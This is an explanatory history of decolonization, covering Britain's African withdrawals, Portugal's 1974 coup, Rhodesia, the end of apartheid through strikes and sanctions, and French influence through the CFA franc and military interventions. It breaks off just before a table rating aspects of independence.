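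Macmillan had by then told the South African parliament, on 3 February 1960, that a "wind of change" was blowing through Africa and that the growth of national consciousness was a political fact. He worried that if the West resisted it, the new states would side with the Communists. McIntyre's *Who signed the death warrant for the British Empire?* counts fourteen colonies that became independent under Macmillan, eleven of them in Africa. The speech announced a policy already under way, as Britain was holding its conference on Kenya at the same time. But once he had said this in public, his officials would have found it much harder to go back to a slow timetable.

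In early 1959 British officials were thinking of independence for Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, in about 1970. Because it was a trust territory, Julius Nyerere, the leader of its main nationalist party, had been able to put his case to the UN in New York. His party dominated elections, and the government had few police to control the country if he turned against it. In May 1960 Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary, greatly sped up the plan.

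Part of the reason was Somaliland. In 1949 the UN had decided that Italian Somaliland would become independent after about ten years under Italian supervision. As the date approached, politicians in neighboring British Somaliland asked to join it, and Britain let the territory go in June 1960. This made it hard to tell Nyerere that Tanganyika, which was better prepared, had to wait. Macleod also made his decision as the Commonwealth's prime ministers met in London, weeks after South African police had killed 69 people at Sharpeville. Britain wanted to show the Commonwealth's Asian and African members that its policy was different from South Africa's.

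Tanganyika became independent in December 1961. Uganda followed in 1962 and Kenya in 1963, although in 1959 officials had been considering dates in the 1970s for both. Nyasaland and Northern Rhodesia became Malawi and Zambia in 1964. Each departure made the next colony's demand for independence more credible and a refusal harder to justify. But the sequence alone doesn't prove that one departure caused the next, because a common cause, such as Britain's declining interest in its colonies, could also have produced departures close together.

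### Did norms end empire, or follow power?

The political scientist Neta Crawford argues in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that ethical arguments gradually made colonialism indefensible. For centuries rulers had hardly needed to justify conquest. Campaigns against slavery and forced labor made them claim that they governed for their subjects' benefit, and critics could then hold them to this claim. She points to 1919, when the victors of the First World War took Germany's colonies as "mandates" and agreed to report on them to the League of Nations every year. They were powerful enough to annex the colonies outright, as earlier victors usually had.

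Robert Jackson, another political scientist, makes a related case in *Quasi-States* (1990) and a 1993 essay on the influence of ideas on decolonization. He starts from the weakness of many new states. In the 1880s European governments treated a territory's lack of an effective state as permission to take it over. In 1960 the Congo could not control its own army, yet it kept its seat at the UN, and its borders survived. If power alone decided who became a state, we would expect the Congo to have been carved up. Jackson concludes that the rules had changed, and that a former colony now had a right to independence whether or not it could govern itself.

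The opposing view is that norms followed power. In *Rethinking the End of Empire*, Tesser argues that great powers often created new states by recognizing them, in response to unrest that was less nationalist than it looked from a distance. Many local leaders had wanted autonomy or equality rather than independence. Recognizing a state also let a great power keep informal influence through a friendly elite. Ideas still play some role in this account, because officials had to believe that a riot over wages or land was a demand for nationhood before they would respond by recognizing a new state.

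The events of November 1956 are probably the best evidence for the explanation based on power. In the same week, the General Assembly told Britain and France to leave Egypt and the Soviet Union to leave Hungary. Britain left because it needed dollars, while the Soviet Union stayed because it needed nothing that the Assembly's majority could withhold.

The UN also applied its new norm selectively. On 15 December 1960, the day after Resolution 1514, the Assembly adopted guidelines that defined a colony, in the first instance, as a territory geographically separate from the country ruling it. This covered Angola but left out the non-Russian peoples of the Soviet Union and minorities inside the new states. Belgium had argued for years that the UN should protect such groups too. It had an obvious motive for changing the subject, as did the Assembly's majority for rejecting the idea.

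The timing supports the same conclusion. Nearly twenty years passed between the Atlantic Charter and Resolution 1514, and most of the major colonial withdrawals had happened or been agreed by the time the Assembly voted. Watts, in *The 'Wind of Change'*, accepts that a hostile international environment affected when British colonies in Africa became independent, but weighs this against British policymakers' own calculations.

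Crawford and Jackson's argument is stronger for small colonies that nobody was fighting over. In the 1970s Britain still ruled islands that it had long considered too small to be states. A review in 1973 and 1974 found that its remaining dependencies were liabilities, and in June 1975 the foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told their administrators that Britain had acquired them for reasons that no longer applied. According to McIntyre, Britain hurried the Pacific islands toward independence to avoid accusations of colonialism from the UN majority. The islands had no armies and no one was threatening the pound, but embarrassment was enough because Britain had so little reason to stay. Portugal and South Africa faced the same accusations throughout the 1960s but kept their territories.

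## Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa: the last holdouts

By the end of 1964 most of Africa was independent, but Portugal was fighting to keep Angola, Mozambique and Guinea, and white settlers governed Rhodesia and South Africa. Portugal gave up its African colonies in 1974 and 1975. Rhodesia became independent under majority rule in 1980, as Zimbabwe, and South Africa held its first election open to all adults in 1994.

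Portugal kept its colonies longer than Britain or France partly because it was a dictatorship, so voters could not turn out a government that fought expensive wars. In Rhodesia and South Africa, a white settler minority governed and excluded the majority from political power. Harold Macmillan could give up Kenya and go on living in England, but white Rhodesians who conceded majority rule would have to live under it or emigrate.

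### Portugal: three wars and a captains' coup

António de Oliveira Salazar, who had ruled Portugal since 1932, denied it had any colonies. In 1951 his government renamed the colonies "overseas provinces" of a single nation. Miguel Bandeira Jerónimo and António Costa Pinto explain in *The Ends of European Colonial Empires* (2015) that Portugal modernized its colonies' administration and economy while resisting political and civic rights for Africans.

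Revolts broke out in Angola in early 1961, and war followed in Guinea in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964. By the late 1960s defense took roughly 40 percent of the Portuguese state budget. Young men had to serve for up to four years, usually two of them in Africa. Around 1.5 million people left Portugal between 1960 and 1974, out of a population of about nine million. Most left for better wages, but many young men were also avoiding the draft. Emigration probably helped the regime for a while, because discontented people left and the money emigrants sent home paid for imports.

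Portugal's allies did little to force it out. The United States voted against Portugal at the UN in 1961, but soon became more cautious because it wanted to keep using an air base in the Azores. This reversed the position during the Suez crisis, when Britain had needed American dollars. In the same volume, Luís Nuno Rodrigues argues that relations with other imperial and formerly imperial states helped shape Portugal's policy, and questions the usual emphasis on its authoritarian political culture. Portuguese voters couldn't stop the wars because they lived under a dictatorship, but that doesn't explain why other countries let the wars continue.

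The wars went differently in each colony. In Angola, three rival independence movements fought one another, and Portugal was keeping control fairly easily. In Guinea, the rebels acquired Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in 1973 and declared independence that September. Marcelo Caetano, who had succeeded Salazar in 1968, refused to negotiate over Guinea because he thought doing so would set a precedent for Angola and Mozambique.

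The army was also running out of career officers, since few young men now applied to the military academy. In July 1973 the government tried to fix this with a decree that let conscript officers join the regular officer corps after a short course and count their earlier service toward seniority. Regular captains, many of whom had done several tours in Africa, saw that less-trained men would overtake them. They began meeting in secret in September. The government backed down over the decree, but by then the captains were organized and had begun to discuss how to end the wars.

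In February 1974 General António de Spínola, who had commanded the army in Guinea, published a book arguing that Portugal could not win by force. Caetano dismissed him. On 25 April the captains' organization, the Armed Forces Movement, sent troops into Lisbon, and Caetano surrendered the same day. Almost nobody fought for him, though his secret police shot four people dead in the crowd.

Portuguese junior officers overthrew Caetano's government largely because they wanted to leave Africa. Censorship had kept the public from organizing against the wars there, but the government could not fight them without these officers. In France, by contrast, conscripts had helped to stop a 1961 coup by officers who wanted to keep Algeria.

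Spínola became president and hoped to keep the colonies in a federation, but troops in Africa were already making local truces and did not want to be the last to die. Portugal recognized Guinea's independence in September 1974, and Mozambique and Angola became independent in 1975. About half a million settlers moved to Portugal.

### Rhodesia: sanctions and two neighbors

Rhodesia's settlers had governed themselves since 1923 and had their own army. In 1965 there were about 220,000 of them among more than four million Africans. When Britain refused to grant independence without progress toward majority rule, Prime Minister Ian Smith declared it anyway on 11 November. Britain ruled out using force, and its prime minister, Harold Wilson, predicted that sanctions would end the rebellion in "weeks rather than months."

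The UN Security Council banned some trade with Rhodesia in 1966 and nearly all of it in 1968. But South Africa and Portugal ignored the bans, so Rhodesian traders could send tobacco and minerals through South Africa or Mozambique with false papers. The British navy patrolled off the Mozambican port of Beira to stop oil tankers, but oil reached Rhodesia by other routes, and subsidiaries of the British companies Shell and BP helped to supply it. From 1971 to 1977 American law allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome. Local factories began making goods that Rhodesia had imported, and the economy kept growing until the mid-1970s.

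Sanctions left Rhodesia dependent on South Africa and Mozambique, and the coup in Lisbon soon led to a hostile government in Mozambique. The new government let the guerrillas of the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU) use its territory, which opened a long frontier that Rhodesia did not have enough men to guard. In March 1976 Mozambique closed the border to trade, at great cost to itself. Nearly all of Rhodesia's fuel and exports then had to pass through South Africa.

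South Africa's prime minister, John Vorster, had come to see Rhodesia as a liability. Cuban troops had arrived in Angola in 1975, and he feared that a long war in Rhodesia would bring them there too. He had already withdrawn the South African police who were helping Smith. In 1976 South Africa slowed Rhodesia's rail traffic and held up its fuel and ammunition. That September, after meeting Vorster and the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, Smith announced that he accepted majority rule within two years.

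Smith then tried to choose his successors. In 1978 he made a deal with Bishop Abel Muzorewa and other African leaders who had no large guerrilla army. Muzorewa won an election in April 1979, but whites kept control of the army, police and civil service, and no country recognized his government. The war spread, and the army was calling up white men in their fifties while more than 1,000 whites a month were leaving.

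Britain brought all sides to Lancaster House in London that September. The guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe of ZANU and Joshua Nkomo, might have preferred to fight on, but Mozambique and Zambia had suffered badly from Rhodesian raids and pressed them to settle. The agreement of 21 December 1979 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites and, for ten years, barred the government from forcing them to sell their farms without full compensation. Mugabe's party won 57 of the other 80 seats, and Zimbabwe became independent on 18 April 1980.

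### South Africa: black labor without black citizens

South Africa was much stronger than Rhodesia. It had about 4.5 million whites in 1980, roughly a sixth of the population, along with large gold mines and its own arms industry. No neighbor could cut off its fuel. But its white-owned mines, farms and factories depended on black labor.

The National Party introduced apartheid after winning the 1948 election, aiming to keep this labor while denying the workers any claim on the state. The government planned to turn ten "homelands," covering about 13 percent of the land, into African nations. A 1970 law made every African a citizen of one of them, including people who had never lived there. Between 1976 and 1981 the government declared four of them independent, and about eight million people lost their South African citizenship. When France had made its African subjects citizens, they had demanded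 equal pay and benefits. The South African government hoped to avoid such demands by making its African workers foreigners.

The system also kept wages low. Africans needed a pass to live in a city, and an employer who fired a worker could have him sent back to a rural area. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood points out in *Forging Democracy from Below* that this made it easier to get rid of union activists. Afrikaner politicians and English-speaking businessmen disagreed about many things, but both benefited from controlling where Africans could live and from denying them legal unions and the vote.

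### From the Durban strikes to legal unions

On 9 January 1973, workers at a brick factory in Durban went on strike for higher pay, and strikes spread through the city, although it was illegal for Africans to strike. South African History Online's *1973 Durban Strikes* counts nearly 100,000 strikers by the end of March, about half of Durban's African workers. Other counts give about 60,000 for those months and 100,000 only for the whole year.

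The strikes surprised employers, and many scholars have called them spontaneous. Cottle (2020), in *Long Waves of Strikes in South Africa*, disagrees. He dates the start of the wave to a bus drivers' strike in 1972 and thinks informal committees organized much of it. Workers gave no warning and then refused to join talks, which the minister of labor took at the time as a sign of planning. Refusing to talk also made it harder for police to find and arrest the leaders.

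The government gave Africans a limited right to strike later in 1973. In 1977 it appointed the Wiehahn Commission to study labor relations, and it legalized black unions in 1979. At first the law covered only workers with permanent rights to live in a city. According to *Trade Unions in South Africa*, a 1987 party article from the World Socialist Movement, the aim was to create a privileged group of black workers. The government later extended union rights to migrants.

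Legalization had the opposite effect from what the government wanted. The new unions grew from 70,000 members in 1979 to 300,000 in 1983, and used their legal status to win formal recognition from employers. Amandla!'s *1973 Strikes* reports 130 recognition agreements by 1981 for one federation alone. Cottle's figures show how much strikes increased. The averages for the 1970s in this table follow from the percentage increases he gives:

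| Yearly average | 1970s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | About 180 | 596 |
| Strikers | About 28,000 | 214,432 |
| Working days lost | About 54,000 | 1,135,709 |

Changes in industry had made these strikes harder to break. By 1985 only 13 percent of black workers in manufacturing were unskilled, while 76 percent were semiskilled. Employers could still fire strikers, but training replacements took time. Two-thirds of the strikes were over by the second day. About half concerned dismissals, discipline and the power of supervisors.

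Strike totals also leave out some of what employers lost. The chairman of Mercedes-Benz South Africa complained that workers had been in control of one plant since 1987 and that supervisors did not dare go onto its assembly lines. Daily production of Honda cars there had fallen from 70 to 40. He had an interest in blaming the workers, but many other employers also feared losing control to their workers.

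Strikes in South Africa peaked at 1,148 in 1987. EBSCO's *South African Black Workers Strike* counts more than 6.6 million working days lost to wage disputes that year, and another 2.5 million on May Day. In the largest strike, about 300,000 mineworkers stopped work for three weeks for a 30 percent raise, according to Green and Hirsch (1987). The companies dismissed tens of thousands of them, and the strike failed. About half of black mineworkers were still unskilled in 1985, which may help explain why the mine owners could hold out.

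### The township revolt and the debt crisis

In September 1984 a new constitution gave Indians and people of mixed ancestry their own chambers in parliament but still excluded Africans. Protests over rents began that month in the townships south of Johannesburg and spread across the country. People boycotted schools and shops, stopped paying rent, and attacked black councillors and policemen whom they considered collaborators. The United Democratic Front, an alliance of hundreds of local groups, coordinated much of the movement.

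The South African government sent soldiers into the townships and declared a partial state of emergency in July 1985 and a national one in June 1986. It detained tens of thousands of activists, and by 1987 it had largely suppressed the street protests. Strikes, meanwhile, rose to a record. Geoffrey Wood (1989), in *Strikes and Stayaways in Relation to Political Developments in South Africa 1970-1987*, concludes that repression moved the conflict into the workplace instead of ending it. Workers also held "stayaways," in which people across many industries stayed home for a day or more to make a political demand. Bans on meetings and organizations didn't keep workers apart, because they met every day in factories the government couldn't close.

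Meanwhile, South Africa had become vulnerable to its foreign bank lenders. Coulibaly finds in *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* that loans had averaged 40 percent of the country's foreign liabilities since 1970 but made up more than 60 percent by 1985. About 70 percent of the loans were due within a year, so the country needed the banks to keep renewing them.

At the end of July 1985, Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, stopped lending to South Africa, and other banks followed. Its chairman later said the unrest had made lending too risky. People had expected President P. W. Botha to announce major reforms in his speech on 15 August, but he offered very little. The rand fell steeply. In September the government stopped repaying the principal on $13.6 billion of debt, about 60 percent of the total.

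That month the chairman of Anglo American, the country's biggest mining company, led a group of executives to Zambia to meet the exiled leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), the main black liberation movement. The government had banned the ANC in 1960.

### Wood's argument

Elisabeth Wood uses these events to explain why a government with an undefeated army gave up power. She compares South Africa with El Salvador, where peasants and guerrillas fought a landowning elite. Her argument has five steps:

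1. Employers earn higher profits because the state represses their workers, so they support an undemocratic government.
2. Workers and the poor keep up strikes, boycotts and protests for years. The state can contain them by force but can't end them.
3. The leaders of this movement become people without whom no settlement will last.
4. Strikes, sanctions, sabotage and the cost of repression reduce what employers gain from the old system. Enough of them decide that they would do better under democracy, and they press the government to negotiate.
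5. Each side still needs the other to produce anything, so they can make a bargain in which the majority gets the vote and the owners keep their property.

The fourth step can be simplified to a condition. Employers will accept democracy when:

*expected income under democracy > income under white rule − losses from unrest, sanctions and repression*

Workers could make repression less rewarding for employers by striking, and they could make the alternative more attractive by promising not to confiscate property. They only had to make repression worse for employers than the alternative, whereas the consent theory of power would have required them to make government impossible.

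Wood's central claim is that the transition would not have happened when it did, or as it did, without sustained mobilization. She does not claim that workers alone ended apartheid. The timing partly supports her. The executives went to Zambia during the township revolt, but two years before strikes peaked. The revolt and the debt crisis therefore probably did more than strikes to change their minds initially, while the record strikes afterward showed them that the state of emergency had not restored control.

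### Were sanctions the real cause?

Campaigners persuaded more than 26 American states and 90 cities to act against companies doing business in South Africa, according to Conciliation Resources. In 1986 the US Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto of sanctions and banned new investment, new bank loans and some imports, but not gold, diamonds or strategic minerals. Coulibaly reports that 350 to 400 American companies had direct investments in South Africa in early 1984, and 136 of them remained by mid-1988. Many of those that left sold their businesses cheaply to white South Africans, who kept them running.

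The trade sanctions seem to have done little overall. South Africa's imports and exports kept growing, partly because traders sent goods through third countries. But Hamill, in *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)*, cites an estimate that getting around the oil embargo cost the government about $2 billion a year.

The loss of foreign capital was more serious. Coulibaly compares the economy before, during and after the main sanctions period:

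| Average annual growth | 1976–84 | 1985–93 | 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.2% | −2.6% | 5.0% |
| Capital per worker | 3.5% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Output per worker | 2.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% |

Coulibaly attributes the decline to financial isolation and rejects political unrest as a cause, which counts against Wood. He notes that investors rated South Africa as riskier just before 1985 than they did on average over the next eight years. But the townships were already in revolt before 1985, so this comparison can't show that unrest did no harm. Investment had also almost stopped growing between 1976 and 1984, before most of the financial sanctions. This period began with the Soweto uprising, when police shot schoolchildren and protests spread to many other townships. Unrest is only one possible explanation for the slowdown, since apartheid also kept most of the population too poor to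 buy much of what the factories made.

In the main version of Coulibaly's model, financial isolation reduced annual output growth by 0.33 percentage points. Actual growth fell by 1.4 points, so on these numbers isolation accounts for about a quarter of the slowdown.

The effects of sanctions and unrest are also hard to separate because unrest brought on many of the sanctions. Banks left when the townships revolted, and television pictures of police beating protesters helped persuade Congress to impose sanctions. Wood counts sanctions among the uprising's costs to employers. This influence through others resembles Galtung's chain of nonviolence, since black South Africans could not withdraw American loans themselves but could influence people who could.

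The conservative Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* argued that the measures had backfired, pointing out that the Conservative Party, which wanted stricter apartheid, had become the official opposition in the white parliament. The party gained that position in 1987, but it had split from the National Party five years earlier over Botha's reforms, so sanctions can't be the main reason it existed. F. W. de Klerk, who succeeded Botha in 1989, at first called sanctions counterproductive. Twenty years later he estimated that they had probably cost South Africa 1.5 percent of growth a year.

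### The Soviet collapse and de Klerk's decision

On 2 February 1990 de Klerk announced that he would lift the bans on the ANC and the South African Communist Party and release Nelson Mandela, the ANC leader who had been in prison since 1962. The Berlin Wall had fallen less than three months earlier. De Klerk later said that history had opened a window and that the terms would never again be so favorable.

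The Soviet collapse made this decision easier to defend to white voters. Ellis writes in *The South African Communist Party and the Collapse of the Soviet Union* that the government had for forty years presented international communism as the source of all political evil. The ANC was allied with the Communists and had relied on the Soviet bloc for money, weapons and training. As that support disappeared, de Klerk could hope to negotiate with a weaker and less socialist opponent.

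Hamill thinks this explanation gives the government too much credit for good timing. The end of the Cold War also took away South Africa's main argument for Western support. The televised protests in Leipzig and Prague were not reassuring to a government that represented a small minority. And the ANC's guerrillas had never seriously threatened the state, so losing Soviet weapons weakened the ANC less than it seemed to. Its strength came from the number of people who would strike or vote for it.

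Some of the change had also begun before the Berlin Wall fell. Officials were holding secret talks with Mandela well before then, and Botha himself met him in July 1989. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to withdraw from Namibia, after its air force had begun to lose its advantage over Angola's Soviet-supplied planes.

De Klerk still had a choice. His army was intact, the state of emergency had quieted the townships, and Botha would probably have tried to hold on longer if a stroke had not weakened him in January 1989. Another leader might have insisted that the ANC give up violence before legalizing it. De Klerk's decision probably explains much of why the talks began in 1990. It explains less about how they ended, because he did not get the settlement he wanted.

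### The bargain of 1990–94

De Klerk wanted a constitution in which whites would keep a permanent share of power and could block major changes. Formal talks opened in December 1991, and in March 1992 nearly 69 percent of white voters supported continuing them. The talks broke down that summer after negotiators disagreed over how large a majority would be needed to adopt a constitution, and after a massacre in the township of Boipatong that the ANC blamed partly on the police.

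The unions held a two-day general strike in August, and millions stayed home. In September de Klerk accepted that an elected assembly would write the final constitution. The ANC made concessions too. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader, proposed that it share power for a fixed period and guarantee the jobs and pensions of white officials, who could otherwise have obstructed the new government. Under the interim constitution of 1993, parties with enough votes would govern in coalition for up to five years.

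About 14,000 people died in political violence between de Klerk's speech and the election, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist party. In April 1994 the ANC won 63 percent of the vote, and Mandela became president. Africa Portal's *Democracy Works South Africa Country Report* (2023) notes that many people were surprised when the new parliament adopted a liberal constitution in 1996, with an independent judiciary and protection for property rights.

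Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes one part of the settlement as a deal in which the new leaders promised to protect private property and the overwhelmingly white economic elite accepted measures to bring black South Africans into business. This is very close to the bargain Wood's argument predicts. The ANC had other reasons to be moderate, since it had lost its Soviet backers and needed foreign investors to come back.

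## French-speaking Africa after 1960: formal independence and real power

The ANC took over the South African state in 1994 but left most of the country's wealth in white hands. In 1960 most of France's African colonies made a more lopsided bargain. They got their own governments and seats at the UN, but France kept troops in their countries, advisers in their ministries and a large say over their money. Critics call this neocolonialism, meaning continued outside control of a formally independent state through money, trade, troops or client rulers.

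Empires had ruled this way before. *Unfinished Decolonisation and Globalisation* (Hack, 2019) cites the historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson, who argued in 1953 that Victorian Britain preferred to control other countries informally and annexed them only when that failed. Either way, it needed local elites who found cooperation worthwhile. France kept its influence over its former colonies much longer than Britain, which had hoped to lead its own informally after 1945. Hack thinks Britain's hope soon looked fanciful, partly because the superpowers had far more to offer these countries.

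### What France kept

France signed military agreements with all its former colonies south of the Sahara except Guinea, according to DeVore's *Strategic Satisficing*. With these agreements, France protected the governments in power and expected privileged economic and political ties in return (Durez 2020, *El intervencionismo militar de Francia en África*). Parts of the first agreements were secret (Rafidinarivo 2019, *Security Reform of France African Policy Cooperation*).

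Some agreements also covered minerals. In 1961, a year after France tested its first atomic bomb, Ivory Coast, Niger and Dahomey (now Benin) promised to offer France their uranium, oil and other strategic materials before selling to anyone else.

Charles de Gaulle ran relations with these countries from his own office rather than through the foreign ministry. His adviser Jacques Foccart had a staff of 150, saw him daily, and worked with French intelligence on coups and mercenary operations that did not involve the regular army.

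France needed fewer soldiers for this than it had needed to govern. In September 1960 it decided to cut its African garrisons tenfold, to 6,000 men by 1970, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1963-2011 50 years OPEX*. The remaining troops held bases near ports and airfields, and France could fly in more.

### How the CFA franc limited a government

France created the CFA franc in 1945, when the initials stood for "French colonies in Africa." Fourteen countries now use it, eight in a West African currency union and six in a Central African one. After independence, the system had four main rules:

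1. The CFA franc had a fixed exchange rate with the French franc, and later with the euro.
2. The French Treasury guaranteed that people could exchange it, and would lend to the African central banks if they ran out of foreign currency.
3. In return, the central banks deposited much of their foreign reserves with the French Treasury. For West Africa the share was 50 percent before the latest reform, according to Clifford Chance's *Reform of the CFA franc in West Africa* (2020).
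4. Money could move freely between the member countries and France.

If the world price of cocoa falls by half, a country with its own currency can let that currency lose value, which raises what growers earn in local money and discourages imports. A CFA member couldn't do this alone, because it shared the currency with its neighbors and needed French agreement. It also couldn't keep interest rates far below French ones, since investors would have moved their money to Paris. It had to cut spending and wages or borrow abroad, often from France.

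This happened in the late 1980s, when cocoa and coffee prices fell. The exchange rate had not changed since 1948 (Africanews, 2019), and governments cut salaries for years to defend it. In January 1994, the CFA franc lost half its value overnight. An import priced at 100 French francs rose from 5,000 to 10,000 CFA francs. Exporters gained, but families in the cities paid more for fuel and medicine. In allAfrica's *The CFA Franc Is Not a Currency. It Is a Constitutional Constraint* (2026), Loic Gapin recalls that his father, a civil servant in Cameroon, had already stopped driving his Peugeot because he couldn't afford fuel, and that his mother sold food in front of their house.

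African presidents formally approved the devaluation, but an account republished by Orishas Finance claims that France had announced it to them against their wishes.

The system also had benefits. Inflation in West African CFA countries has usually been low, while in neighboring Ghana it passed 50 percent in late 2022. By the end, France was losing money on the African reserves it held. It paid at least 0.75 percent on the deposits when comparable ones earned less than zero, which cost it €62.6 million in 2019, according to Financial Afrik's *Franc CFA la garantie n'a plus été utilisée depuis 30 ans* (2020). The critics' better argument is that African voters had little influence over a policy that affected everything they bought.

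### The price of refusing: Guinea

After Guinea's "no" vote in 1958, France withdrew its officials, aid and investment and closed its market to Guinean goods, according to EBSCO's *Guinea Gains Independence from France*. Guinea had few trained people to replace the French, who had let hardly any Guineans study in France. The United States at first withheld recognition for fear of offending de Gaulle.

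In March 1960 President Sékou Touré took Guinea out of the franc zone. Time's *Touré's Troubles* reported that he had secured a $35 million Soviet credit, and that his treasury was so short of cash that it had tried to borrow from private French banks. Touré decreed that the new Guinean franc had no value in foreign trade. Maurice Robert, a French intelligence officer, later wrote that his service had flooded Guinea with forged banknotes to ruin the currency. Guinea kept running short of foreign currency, and *Monetary Sovereignty in One Country?*, a study of the Guinean franc, argues that the attempt at monetary independence made the shortages worse.

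Touré caused some of the damage himself. His state trading agency was deep in debt, and according to a profile on the history site webGuinée, relations were bad because of Guinea's treatment of French residents as well as France's efforts to isolate the country. Gerits (2019) disputes the usual view that France was simply punishing Guinea, and thinks disagreements about cultural aid largely drove French policy. But however much of the hardship France had intended, other African leaders could see that refusing its terms had badly hurt Guinea.

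Mali created its own currency in 1962 but agreed within five years to return to the franc zone. Mauritania and Madagascar left the zone in 1973 and stayed out.

### Counting the interventions

The number of French military interventions depends on what one counts:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AFP's *French army interventions in Africa* (2022) | More than three dozen | Deployments to Africa since decolonization |
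| The Conversation's *The flawed logic behind French military interventions in Africa* | More than 50 | Interventions in Africa, 1960 to 2020 |
| DeVore | 309, of which 44 percent in sub-Saharan Africa | All operations abroad since 1945, including disaster relief and evacuations |

DeVore's figures imply about 136 operations in sub-Saharan Africa, but many had little to do with control. The best single figure is probably "more than 50", or almost one a year.

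Many of these operations kept a friendly ruler in office. In 1964 French paratroopers restored Gabon's president, Léon M'ba, within days of a coup. France intervened repeatedly in Chad, which de Gaulle compared to a worm-eaten part of a wall that still had to stay standing. As recently as February 2019, French jets deployed in the region to fight jihadists destroyed a column of about 50 rebel pickup trucks that was threatening Chad's president.

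France did not rescue every African president who faced overthrow. When crowds brought down President Fulbert Youlou of Congo-Brazzaville in 1963, de Gaulle refused to intervene because saving him might have meant killing one or two thousand people.

African rulers also learned how to get France to intervene for them. In 1977 and 1978 Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, formerly the Belgian Congo, persuaded France that rebels invading from Angola were working for the Soviet Union or Cuba. According to The Conversation, later research found that the rebels had no backing from the Eastern bloc. Mobutu was a client of France, but he also used France against his own people. French help kept him in power, and he plundered the country for another two decades.

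### Nkrumah and the dependency theorists

Kwame Nkrumah gave the best-known definition of neocolonialism in *Neo-Colonialism: The Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965). In his account, a neocolonial state has all the outward signs of sovereignty, but outsiders direct its economy and therefore its politics. These outsiders may be the former ruler, another country or a group of financial interests. Nkrumah thought this was in one way worse than colonial rule, because the people in control did not have to justify their actions at home. He wanted African countries to unite because he believed small states were too weak to bargain alone.

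The dependency theorists, many of them Latin American, placed the cause in trade itself. In a simplified version, their argument has four steps:

1. Poor countries export raw materials and import manufactured goods.
2. Over time, raw materials buy fewer manufactured goods, as the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued in 1950.
3. Much of the profit goes abroad, and most of the rest goes to a local elite that benefits from keeping things as they are.
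4. The country therefore fails to build industries of its own and stays dependent.

On this view, nobody in Paris needs to give orders. The Egyptian economist Samir Amin applied this view in the 1960s to Ivory Coast, which was growing quickly. He argued that it was not developing an economy that could sustain itself.

Nkrumah's version fits Gabon in 1964 well, because French soldiers decided who governed. The dependency version is harder to test. South Korea and Taiwan, both former Japanese colonies, became rich by trading with rich countries, so dependence on foreign markets doesn't have to be permanent. The theory would also be impossible to disprove if a government that obeys France is considered controlled, and one that wins concessions from France is considered only less tightly controlled.

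### Nationalizing, bargaining and changing patrons

Independent governments often did things that their former rulers disliked and that a colony could not have done. In 1967, Zaire took over the Belgian company that mined most of its copper. Algeria let French companies keep their oil rights in 1962 but took 51 percent of their holdings in 1971. Mauritania nationalized its French-controlled iron mines in 1974.

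Governments could also play one patron against another. Guinea let American interests mine bauxite, the ore of aluminum, at Boké and gave the Soviet Union similar deposits at Kindia, according to webGuinée. This gave Guinea some room to bargain, but much of the Soviet share went toward paying off old debts. Nationalized mines still had to sell at world prices and often had to hire foreign engineers. Sovereignty gave governments bargaining power, and those with a mineral that several buyers wanted benefited most.

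### The currency reform and the departure of the troops

On 21 December 2019 Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast announced a reform of the West African CFA franc. The central bank no longer has to keep reserves in Paris, and France gave up its regular seats on the bank's governing bodies. But according to Banque de France's *A guarantee of stability*, the fixed rate and the French guarantee remain, and France can appoint a representative again if it might have to pay out under the guarantee. Changing either also requires a decision by the EU's Council. The six Central African countries that use their own CFA franc kept the old rules.

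Ouattara said the members had wanted to keep the fixed rate to attract investment. *Franc CFA : la farce de mauvais goût de Macron et Ouattara* (2021) argues that France dropped the most embarrassing features to keep control of the rest. The reform was more than cosmetic, because it removed a French veto from ordinary decisions, but it kept the rule that most limits governments.

The currency was also supposed to become the "eco," the name of a currency planned by the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). ECOWAS has missed four launch dates since 2005 and now intends to start in 2027 with whichever countries qualify, according to allAfrica's *La CEDEAO réaffirme le lancement de la monnaie unique en 2027*.

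French troops left much faster. Revue Conflits' *De la fin des bases à la diplomatie d'appui* gives the details for the last three countries in this table:

| Country | End of the French military presence |
|---|---|
| Mali | August 2022, after two coups |
| Burkina Faso | February 2023, after a coup |
| Niger | December 2023, after a coup |
| Chad | 31 January 2025; about 1,000 troops had remained |
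| Ivory Coast | Base handed over on 20 February 2025; a small detachment stayed |
| Senegal | 17 July 2025, when the last 350 soldiers left |

By 2026 France's only permanent base in Africa was in Djibouti, with about 1,500 troops, according to Sahel Intelligence's *La France reconfigure sa présence militaire*. This excludes Réunion and Mayotte, Indian Ocean islands that France still governs. France and Gabon share a former French base as a training center, and France still trains with the armies of Gabon and Ivory Coast.

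Macron has presented the withdrawals as a French decision to correct an outdated policy. The Nigerien academic Seidik Abba denies this in allAfrica's *Macron Seeks to Reset France's Africa Policy Amid Shrinking Influence*, and points to pressure from African governments and hostility among young people. Abba is clearly right about Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose new military rulers expelled the French. Macron's version fits Ivory Coast and Gabon better, where the two sides negotiated a smaller French presence.

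The three governments that expelled French troops still use the CFA franc, even though they left ECOWAS in January 2025. In January 2026 Mali's finance ministry denied that a joint currency was about to be launched, as Al Jazeera's *مالي تنفي قرب إطلاق عملة موحَّدة لتحالف دول الساحل* reported. A government can close a foreign base by withdrawing its permission, but leaving a currency affects every bank account, wage and debt in the country, and people who expect the new money to lose value will try to move their savings abroad before the switch.

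### Four marks for recovered power

A former colony may control its army but not its money, so it is more useful to rate four aspects of independence separately than to give a single yes or no. These are legal sovereignty, control of force, control of money and resources, and the ability to leave an arrangement. In the table below, 0 means that outsiders mostly decide, 1 that control is shared or doubtful, and 2 that the government decides. The scores for Niger are rough judgments, and a total would hide the differences between them.

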